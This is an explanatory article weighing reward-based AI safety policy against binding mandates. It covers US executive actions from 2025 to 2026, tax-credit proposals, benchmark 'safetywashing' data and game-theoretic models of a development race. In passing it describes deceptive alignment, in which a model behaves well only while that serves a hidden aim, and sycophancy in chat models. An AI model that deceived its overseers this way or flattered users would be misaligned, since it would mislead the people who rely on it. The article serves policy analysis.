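# Incentives-Only AI Safety Policy Versus Binding Mandates

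## What is the dispute about?

AI safety policy consists of the measures governments take to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse or a loss of human control. Much of it concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. A government can reward these companies for working more safely, for instance with a tax credit for safety research. It can also require safe practices by law and punish companies that fall short. Under an incentives-only policy, the government offers rewards for safety but imposes no safety requirements.

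The dispute is about whether rewards alone could make AI safe enough. The question became a practical one in the United States in 2025, when a new administration began removing federal AI rules and discouraging states from writing their own. Some legal scholars looked for safety measures that could survive under those policies and chose rewards. Others replied that a technology this dangerous needs binding rules, and that the race with China makes them more necessary.

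### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

AI labs spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on making their models more capable for every dollar they spend on safety, according to the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel in *Racing to Safety*. The ratio alone is weak evidence that labs spend too little on safety, since carmakers also spend far more on building cars than on testing brakes. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel explain the gap by noting that a lab collects the income from a powerful model, while much of the damage from a grave failure would fall on people who had no say in how the lab worked. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity.

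For example, suppose a developer can spend $10 million on pre-release tests that would eliminate a 1 percent chance of its model causing an accident with $5 billion of damage. The tests would prevent $50 million of expected damage, so they are worth five times their price to society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $5 million, and the other $45 million is the externality. A developer that considers only its own finances will not spend $10 million to avoid a $5 million loss.

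Competition adds a problem that would remain even if the developer bore a good deal more of the harm. Raise its share to 40 percent, or $20 million, and the tests pay for themselves. Now add a rival in the same position, and assume that a company that skips the tests while the other runs them gets to market first and takes $30 million of business from it. The developer's expected result, in millions of dollars, depends on what both companies do:

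| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | −10 | −40 |
| Developer skips the tests | +10 | −20 |

The developer comes out $20 million ahead by skipping testing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip testing and each expects to lose $20 million, although each would lose only $10 million if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The example leaves out customers who would pay more for a safer product. Such customers do give developers a reason to test for everyday faults, such as invented facts in a chatbot's answers. That incentive is probably much weaker for a rare disaster that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

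A reward of more than $20 million for testing would change the developer's choice. So would an expected penalty (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it) of more than $20 million for skipping the tests. The two are interchangeable in theory, but in practice they differ in who pays and whether a developer can refuse.

### Four policies that are easy to confuse

A government that does nothing adds no measures specific to AI safety, but developers remain subject to general law. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told a Politico conference in September 2026 that existing regulations already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools, as White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

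A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces and that may carry no reward. Governments often host the signing. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "police yourselves".

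An incentive, or reward, is a benefit that a government offers for safer conduct and that a developer may refuse without penalty. Examples in Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) include tax credits for safety research and preference in government purchasing.

A mandate, or requirement, is a legal duty that applies whether or not the developer agrees, with a penalty for breach. Arbel describes it as "do this or else". Some requirements are much stricter than others. A legislature may only require companies to publish their safety plans, or it may ban them from releasing certain models without government approval. According to White, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an approval rule of this sort in September 2026. The European Union and several US states have already enacted some kind of requirement.

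Conditions on public money fall near the border between incentives and mandates. A university that takes a federal grant must follow its terms, but it can turn the grant down. Such conditions work as incentives as long as the recipient can realistically do without the money.

Voluntary policy is different from incentive-based policy, though people often treat them as the same. In the example above, a promise to test does not by itself change any of the numbers in the table. A company that keeps its promise still gives up $20 million, unless breaking it would lose the company customers or staff or damage its reputation. A White House signing ceremony could count as an incentive, since it brings good publicity and Arbel includes government honors among the incentives. But Arbel would give the honor for breakthroughs in safety research, and only to organizations that publish some of their safety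 practices or tools. Companies at a signing ceremony get the publicity before they have done the work.

### How US policy turned

President Biden had moved some way toward requirements. According to the National Law Review's *Winning the Race* (2025), his Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put advanced models under federal oversight, partly through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

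Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. He told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that goal, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. He has since attributed the revocation of Biden's order to Executive Order 14179.

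Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from filling the gap by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, on an amendment from the Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The moratorium was tied to federal funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the opposition, complained that it would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and taking money from a $42 billion federal broadband fund. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the objectors.

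In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, the US administration promised to clear away "red tape" and told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI-related money. The plan is friendlier to safety research than that language suggests. The administration concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes research on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and on methods of control. It also wants federal experts to test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" the developers. All of this is public research or voluntary cooperation. The plan's one incentive for developers is a purchasing rule that would reward political neutrality rather than safety, since agencies would contract only with companies whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological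 bias".

The administration wanted more than voluntary compliance for one hazard, the misuse of custom DNA. Laboratories can order this DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could order what they need to make a dangerous pathogen. The plan proposed to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Advocates of AI mandates make much the same argument about frontier models, saying that voluntary assurances are not enough where a single bad actor can do enormous damage.

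A second attempt to block state AI laws, through the annual defense bill, failed in early December (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose part of their remaining broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants. These conditions are an incentive with large sums behind it, but Washington aimed it at states, to get them to leave developers alone.

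Then, on 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. It asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, and to bar the states from regulating AI development. It also asked Congress to stop states from penalizing a developer when a third party uses the developer's model to break the law. In the example, that last request would shrink the developer's share of the harm and so enlarge the externality. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the document is non-binding and that frontier risks are not a major focus. It infers that the administration would like Congress to take these powers from the states and then leave them unused.

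The White House supported some requirements and subsidies. In the same framework, it asked Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to include features against sexual exploitation and self-harm, and it proposed grants and tax incentives for small businesses that adopt AI. But it proposed neither requirements nor rewards for frontier AI safety. The fourteen months from January 2025 to March 2026 are therefore a poor test of incentives-only policy. The federal government removed requirements and asked for cooperation, but it did not pay developers to be careful, so a bad safety record from those months would be weak evidence against doing so.

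Requirements were back on the agenda within six months. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

### The two positions at their strongest

Some participants in the wider debate reject its premise. Sacks, for example, calls the prediction that AI will drive humanity to extinction a "hoax". The argument over rewards and requirements is mainly between people who agree that developers, left alone, will invest too little in safety.

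The case for rewards starts from how little is known about making AI safe. Arbel points out that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a law based on those benchmarks might certify models as safe just because they are capable. No known AI safety measure is as plainly effective as the three-point seat belt, which governments can simply require, but rewards can fund the search for one. Rules written too early can also do harm. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that society already tends to reward innovation too little, and that overly strong regulation would worsen this and reduce experimentation.

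The dispute is also about China. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that would handle any AI bill the Senate passes, called it "extremely naive" to think that China would follow if America limited itself, White reports. A tax credit avoids that worry because it doesn't slow anyone down. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that a credit can make safety research profitable without making work on more powerful systems unprofitable.

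All this supports rewards but does not yet show that they are enough. Arbel concedes that positive incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, and hopes they will prepare the ground for later mandates. Anyone who defends an incentives-only policy therefore has to go further than the most enthusiastic scholarly advocate of incentives, and argue either that a large enough reward would win over every developer who matters or that mandates would do more harm than the developers who hold out.

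Advocates of requirements argue that the people who bear the risk never agreed to it, and that a reward scheme still lets the developer decide whether to protect them. Lack of information is another problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, which begins by requiring companies to publish information about their systems and adds independent checks on their claims. The report endorses no particular bill, but its finding poses a difficulty for a policy of rewards alone, because a government that cannot see what a developer does cannot tell what it is rewarding.

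In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reverses the argument from China. Abiri calls the belief that a country can gain security by dismantling safety oversight the "Regulation Sacrifice" and considers it self-defeating, because the security dangers of AI call for stronger rules. The table above shows why this might be so, if we replace the companies with countries. The argument is strong for companies under one government. A law that binds both developers in the example, and that the government enforces, removes the $30 million prize for skipping the tests, since neither can get ahead that way. The argument is weaker for countries, because no legislature can bind both the United States and China, and Guthrie's worry remains at least until the two governments reach some agreement.

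Not all frontier developers oppose rules, either. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said at the same September conference that it is good for businesses "to know what the rules of the road are".

### What "adequate safety" would have to mean

Nobody can test either position without first deciding whether to measure average practice across the industry or the conduct of the least careful developer.

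The choice between incentives and mandates depends on the kind of harm. Some harms add up across users. If chatbots give bad medical advice, the total injury depends on how many people use each product, so a policy that improves the most popular ones achieves most of the possible benefit even if a few small companies ignore it. But one company can cause a catastrophe by releasing a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, even if its competitors are careful and the industry's average safety is excellent.

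Incentives-only policy has a fair chance of succeeding by the first yardstick, but it needs wide participation and additionality, meaning that the money pays for safety work companies would not have done anyway. The second yardstick is much harder to meet, because the reward has to persuade the company least interested in it. A mandate covers that company on paper, but it works in practice only if regulators can detect a breach, the penalty is large enough to hurt, and the company is within the government's jurisdiction or wants to sell there. An unenforced mandate can fail by both yardsticks.

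Judging whether a policy is adequate also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. A policy that halves the chance of a disaster may still leave more risk than the public would accept. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are, so a numerical target would rest on contested estimates. It is easier to check whether every frontier developer, not just the typical one, tests its models for dangerous abilities before release and holds back any that fail.

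## What would rewards for AI safety look like, and what is the case for them?

Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, have developed the fullest plan for rewarding AI safety. Their article in the *SMU Law Review* deals with the tax code. In an April 2026 essay, Arbel added government purchasing, patents and public honors. He called the combination "catalytic regulation" because he hopes modest rewards will set off a lasting change in how American labs work.

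### Five rewards

The main reward proposed is a tax credit for safety research. A credit is subtracted from a company's tax bill, so at a rate of 25 percent, a developer that spent $40 million on qualifying research would pay $10 million less tax. The proposal is modeled on the general research credit, particularly its use under the Orphan Drug Act to encourage work on rare diseases. According to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, qualifying work would include alignment research (getting a system to behave as its makers intend), tests of resistance to attack, interpretability and staff training.

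Frontier labs have plenty of money, and Arbel does not claim otherwise. The credit should influence how their research directors assign engineers and chips. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but according to Arbel the team got only 1 to 2 percent.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already published a rival design. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent credit that would expire after ten years. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on safety than in the year before, publish the findings and keep a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

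In the group's worked example, from Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a developer has $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that research spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, this saves the developer $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent on the research. The formula covers all qualifying research rather than just the increase, so a developer that went from $39 million to $40 million would receive the benefit on the full $40 million. Companies that make no profit have no tax to reduce, so Haykel suggests letting them take the credit as cash or sell it.

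Even a true 25 percent credit might be too small. In the earlier example of two rival developers, each needed a reward of more than $20 million to run tests that cost $10 million, but the credit would give each of them $2.5 million.

A separate credit would go to customers. A business that chose an AI service with a safety certificate over one without might get back 10 percent of what it spent. Arbel would base certification on qualities that buyers may undervalue, such as robustness to malicious inputs and resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only while that serves a hidden aim. Certifiers would update their criteria once or twice a year.

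This credit would reach foreign developers that sell in the United States, who are otherwise hard to regulate under American law. Arbel cites the tax break for energy-efficient products, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign what they sold to Americans. But no test for deceptive alignment is as reliable as a meter that measures a refrigerator's electricity use. The credit would also do little about models that people can download and run for free.

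The third proposal, an "AI Safety Charter", would give companies that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, quicker security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. Simpler compliance is worth little while the federal government imposes few rules on AI. If Congress later passed strict rules, simpler compliance could weaken them for the companies in the charter.

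Another drawback of preference in purchasing is that the money goes to the whole company, which can spend it on a more powerful model as easily as a safer one. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled subsidies to competing developers. Subsidizing a developer that was much more safety-conscious than its rivals often made the outcome safer, but subsidizing one that was only somewhat more careful could often make it less safe. This counts against Arbel's claim that catalytic regulation has "little downside", at least for rewards that recipients can spend freely.

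Arbel's fourth reward is a patent. A lab that publishes a better way to inspect a model's reasoning pays to invent it, and competitors can then copy it. Arbel would let the lab patent the method but require it to license the patent to everyone on fair terms and at a modest royalty. This would help if labs now keep valuable safety methods secret. If they already publish them, a royalty would make rivals pay for methods they now get for free, and fewer rivals might use them.

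Finally, Arbel proposes honors, including a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year and a public leaderboard of the labs that first solve recognized safety problems. The evidence comes from two existing programs. The Baldrige award for quality management carries no cash prize, yet a government-commissioned analysis put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Worksites in a voluntary program run by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, have injury rates about half their industry's average. But the program is for worksites with good safety records, so part of the difference existed before they joined. Neither figure measures how a medal would affect an AI lab deciding whether to delay a profitable release.

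### Can the government tell safety research from capability research?

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to the research credit is that tax officials may be unable to distinguish work that makes models safer from work that makes them more powerful. If they can't, the public may end up subsidizing the AI race it wanted to make safer.

Most of the evidence concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the general ability of 26 chat models using their results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on general ability also ranked high on popular safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison,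 the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
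| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

On the first four tests, a developer could improve its "safety" score by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, which means passing off progress in capability as progress in safety. This would not work on the other three tests. Sycophancy, for example, got worse as models became more capable, so a lab that reduced it would have made an improvement that did not come from greater general ability. The models in the study are now old, so today's figures may differ. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of ability, and they advise measuring each one.

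This matters most for the buyers' credit and the leaderboard, because both reward results. Arbel argues that honors can make up for the weakness of tax credits, since a lab cannot consistently fake the achievements that would put it on top of a leaderboard. Arbel is right about faking, but a real achievement can still be mislabeled as safety. If the leaderboard used tests like TruthfulQA, the lab with the most powerful model would usually win without any special effort on safety.

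The research credit has a different problem because it pays for work rather than scores. A tax official would have to decide whether a team was doing safety research or capability research, and often it would be doing both. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers grew out of safety research, but it also made them far more attractive to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that an outsider can detect and count computing power much more easily than tell which kind of research it serves, and that legitimate safety research can itself advance capability.

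One of Arbel's two replies is that the article includes attestation and audit mechanisms designed to deal with the problem. The draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), gives an idea of what these might involve. It proposes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demand detailed records of safety work, draw on its experience of judging research claims and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. Narotzki is less confident in the tax authorities, arguing that they may lack the expertise to evaluate such claims and might need extensive retraining or outside help.

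Arbel's other reply is that cheating would make no economic sense. Labs already have strong incentives to invest in capability, so they would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy into it, and they would risk their reputations. This reply doesn't address relabeling, in which a lab describes work it was going to do anyway as safety research and collects the credit. Relabeling requires little more than paperwork, and the labs with the largest research budgets would gain the most from it.

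A narrower definition of safety research would help. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying fields, and one of them, research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, could cover a good deal of ordinary product design. The group's publication rule is more useful, because it would let outside experts see what the public had paid for. Auditors could also compare the same model before and after a safety technique is applied. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One common calibration measure can be informative for comparing techniques on a single model, but across different models it mostly tracks accuracy.

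These precautions would make the credit harder to abuse but would also shrink it, since much useful work has both purposes. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would accept some waste. In Narotzki's account, they want to start with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would preserve capability research's current advantage. This is reasonable for a small program but riskier for a credit large enough to change what frontier developers do, because each classification mistake would then be expensive.

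### Four arguments for rewards

Arbel argues that rewards can pass when mandates cannot, because a tax credit imposes no compliance costs and no senator has to defend restrictions on American companies. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) similarly judged that rewards would be easier to sell because Republicans had "virtually no appetite" for new AI rules. It was published in March 2025, when Americans for Responsible Innovation was trying to get its credit into the Republican budget bill. Congress had still not created a safety credit in April 2026, when Arbel was arguing for one.

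The politics of mandates have since changed. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order creating the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework is voluntary, but Liu (2026) sees it as an important shift for an administration that had promised to cut back oversight. In September, OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory rules, including independent assessments and pre-release evaluations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

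*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican among its three sponsors. None of the proposals is law, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Rewards may still be easier to pass than mandates, but it is now much harder to argue that mandates have no chance.

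Arbel's argument from ignorance, that rewards can pay for finding out what a safety law should require, holds up better. Gan's model gives some support for paying early. It describes a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research while a regulator limits how much customers lose. In a scenario where an unrestrained lab has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, cuts the chance to 51 percent. Gan presents these figures as the results of assumptions about risk, not as estimates, but the reasoning for an early start is simple, since knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the danger still to come. The model supports early safety research, but it doesn't show that a voluntary credit would produce enough of it, because a regulator sets the limits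 in the model.

Ignorance about what to require of a safe model is also a problem for some of Arbel's own proposals, because the buyers' credit depends on certification, and certifiers would need to know what to require too. Arbel suggests starting with common-sense criteria and revising them often. A legislature could do the same by mandating safety rules and having an agency update them every year. Arbel also lists several points that are already clear enough, including that companies should not release models that can help people build chemical or biological weapons, and that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) can expose hidden weaknesses. The argument from ignorance therefore works against a detailed technical code, but not against a duty to test for known dangers and report the results.

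Arbel's third argument is about company culture, which matters because outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside an AI lab. Much therefore depends on whether the lab's engineers care about safety and have the standing to act on it. Arbel writes that every American lab has an internal "safety faction" and that rewards would give it more influence. The OpenAI team that went short of computing power shows why such a faction might need the help. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, and one of the team's leaders wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

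It is less clear that tax credits and medals can create such a culture. Arbel points to "high reliability organizations" such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants as models, and notes that the nuclear industry founded its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident. But a carrier's crew would be harmed by an accident on board, and air traffic controllers do not lose customers to competitors that cut corners. AI labs do face that kind of competition, and most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. A tax credit might still get a safety team a larger share of the budget, but Arbel offers no direct evidence that it would also give the team the power to stop a release.

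The last argument, made by Arbel, is that rewards leave every later option open. They might also make later regulation easier, because practices that spread through rewards could become the standard of "reasonable care" by which courts judge negligence. A company that ignored a widely used test would then find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

That is plausible for research, since a better safety test remains useful under any law. It is more doubtful for a program that certifies companies as safe. Companies with certificates and medals would have a financial interest in keeping the scheme, and could point to their awards when Congress considers stricter rules. Some people already welcome voluntary action as an alternative to law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) treats the White House accord of September 2026 as a path toward self-regulation.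 A legislature could limit the risk by giving rewards an expiry date, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, and by stating that a certificate is no defense in court.

### Why this is not a case for rewards alone

Arbel concedes that rewards alone may fall short but describes them as compatible with every other kind of regulation. Arbel asks whether the country would be better off with rewards than without them, and a person can answer yes and still think mandates are essential.

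The tax plan has changed on this point. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) reproduces the abstract of the draft, which proposed "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" and spending the proceeds on public safety research. Narotzki explains that the penalties included surcharges on companies that created preventable risks, such as by deploying a system that foreseeably harmed critical infrastructure. Such a surcharge is effectively a mandate, because a developer could not avoid it by declining the credit.

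In the abstract of the published article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel no longer mention escalating penalties. They propose instead to fund public safety initiatives by "recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers". How strongly this would deter unsafe development depends on which benefits the government could take back. If it could recover only the safety credit, an unsafe developer would end up roughly where it would have been without the scheme, and one that had never claimed the credit would lose nothing. If it could also recover the ordinary research credits that technology companies already claim, even developers with no interest in safety rewards would have something to lose. Either way, the plan involves more than handing out money, because someone has to decide which developers were unsafe and make them pay.

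Narotzki reviews the draft favorably, calling tax policy a pragmatic alternative to rigid regulation that may offer the best chance of keeping AI development in line with public safety. Narotzki also sees serious difficulties, since safety has no widely accepted measures, companies would lobby for weak standards and look for loopholes, and some might move abroad to avoid the penalties. The review concludes that the plan is "not a complete solution" and would need regulation and international cooperation alongside it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey a wider range of AI taxes and reach a compatible conclusion, that each tax must fit the particular harm it is meant to reduce. A single credit for "safety" would have to cover harms as different as biased loan decisions and the loss of human control.

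### The free-market case for self-regulation

Other writers oppose mandates but do not propose that the government pay for safety instead. They expect companies to govern themselves, because customers, investors and courts already punish careless ones. *Free to Prosper* (2025), the Competitive Enterprise Institute's advice to the new Congress, commended AI companies for adopting ethical guidelines and responsible practices. It recommended that Congress praise these efforts, resist sweeping legislation and create no new AI agency. It also warned that heavy-handed rules might discourage companies from taking precautions of their own. That can happen when companies aim only to meet the legal minimum.

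Free-market writers also cite history and the value of waiting. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, credits America's light-touch approach to new technology with letting entrepreneurs flourish. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that government should step in only to correct a demonstrated market failure, using a tool that suits the failure and whose benefits exceed its costs. Under its principle of "strategic forbearance", a government that holds back can learn more about a technology before committing to rules.

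Waiting for more information does little harm when mistakes are small and reversible, as with a chatbot that gives poor restaurant advice. It can do great harm when the information comes from a disaster. Requiring a demonstrated failure before acting has the same weakness. Economists can show in advance that developers do not bear all the losses from a catastrophe, but nobody can demonstrate the catastrophe itself until it happens. Forbearance is therefore a good rule for most uses of AI, but a poor one for the few that could kill large numbers of people.

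Free-market writers are also wary of self-regulation backed by state power. Some reformers want an AI version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and can in effect put a firm out of business. A Cato Institute analysis replies that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA. An AI version might write standards, inspect labs, investigate failures and judge cases, and giving each of these powers to a private organization raises separate constitutional questions. Without such powers, though, self-regulation depends on each company's willingness to follow its own rules. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls leaving regulation to the industry alone somewhere between "naïveté and hubris".

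City Journal, which urges technology executives to cooperate on self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If Gavoor is right, a government that credibly promised never to regulate AI would remove one of the industry's main reasons to regulate itself.

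## How do rewards and penalties change an AI race?

A developer that considers only its own finances will take a safety measure if the reward for taking it, plus the expected penalty for skipping it, at least covers the cost. In symbols, it complies when

R + qF ≥ C

where R is the reward, F is the penalty, q is the chance of incurring the penalty and C is the net cost of complying.

The first example in this reference had a developer with no rival. Tests would cost it $10 million and save it $5 million in expected losses, for a net cost of $5 million. The government could get the tests done with a $5 million reward, a $50 million fine that a careless developer has a 10 percent chance of paying, or a $2 million reward combined with a $30 million fine at the same odds. In theory, a dollar of reward motivates the developer as much as a dollar of expected penalty, although the government pays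 the reward whenever a developer complies and imposes the penalty only when one does not.

A race upsets this equivalence in two ways. First, C now depends on how much business is at stake. In the example with a rival, the net cost was $20 million because a developer that tested could lose $30 million of business. If $300 million were at stake, the net cost would be $290 million, and a reward or fine designed for the smaller race would be far too low. Blocking the release of untested models is a penalty that adjusts automatically, because a developer that skips the tests loses whatever the release would have earned. A reward can match this only if the government promises to pay as much as the race is worth.

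Incentives also affect how fast developers move. A developer can spend a cash reward on more chips to speed up, while a fine or a delay slows it down. When careful developers lose because they are slower, this effect on speed can matter more than the incentive's dollar value.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers for a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A safe developer takes precautions, which cost a little and limit it to one step per round. An unsafe developer skips them and moves s steps per round (s > 1), so it always beats a safe rival, but it has a probability p of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

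Suppose that s is 1.5 and p is 60 percent, and that the whole prize is worth 100 per round to a developer moving at the safe speed. Leaving out the small costs and income along the way, a developer's average gain per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 60 per round on average. It wins the whole prize one and a half times as fast, which is worth 150 per round, but has a 40 percent chance of keeping it. Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers earn 30 each, less than the 50 each they would earn if both were safe.

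How often this conflict arises depends on p. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, because the risk then outweighs the gain in speed. But the risk must be higher still for safe development to spread. Han and colleagues imagine a population of developers that copy whoever is doing well. The strategy that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals tends to spread, and the safe strategy earns more only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

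When unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the two thresholds for the risk of failure are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the extra speed is worth the risk, at least to the developers. The range between the thresholds is a dilemma zone, where all developers would be better off if everyone were safe but the unsafe strategy takes over. Above 0.78, unsafe developers fail so often that the safe strategy takes over without intervention.

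Han and colleagues then let safe developers respond to their rivals. Some sanction an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. Others reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response costs the developer some of its own speed. An incentive works if it lowers the upper edge of the dilemma zone, so that safety wins at lower levels of risk. Their formulas give these results for s = 1.5:

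| Incentive | Upper edge of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Sanction that halves the unsafe developer's speed | 0.67 |
| Sanction that removes three quarters of its speed | 0.56 |
| Sanction that stops it | 0.33 |
| Reward that gives as much speed as it costs | 0.78 |
| Reward that costs 1.5 and gives 3 | 0.44 |

The sanctions in the table slow the sanctioner as much as they slow its target. Even so, a sanction that stops the unsafe developer eliminates the zone. Neither developer then reaches the prize, but the safe one would have lost to its unsafe rival anyway, so it gives up almost nothing. Two safe developers never sanction each other, so the threat of sanctions doesn't slow them.

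A reward, by contrast, uses up resources whenever it succeeds, and it helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If it slows the giver by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the recipient by 3, two safe developers that reward each other both move at 2.5 steps per round, which makes them faster than unsafe developers, who move at 1.5. To close the zone completely, the reward would have to bring safe developers to 3 steps per round, twice the unsafe speed. A 25 percent tax credit on safety research is very unlikely to speed them up that much.

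Rewards are also open to free riding in this model. Developers that accept rewards but give none do better than those that give them, so rewarders stay rare. Rewards can still help while some developers give them. In one simulation with a risk of 0.75, rewards that lowered the giver's payoff by 1.5 and raised the recipient's by 3 left fewer unsafe developers than sanctions of the same size. Elsewhere in the dilemma zone, sanctions worked at least as well as rewards.

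When the risk is low (below 0.33), developers as a group would gain from the speed of the unsafe strategy, but a sanction that does little harm to whoever imposes it and a lot to its target can still drive that strategy out. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and, because rewards don't cause it, advise starting with rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is. They prefer sanctions when a high risk can be established early on, as with new aircraft and medical products.

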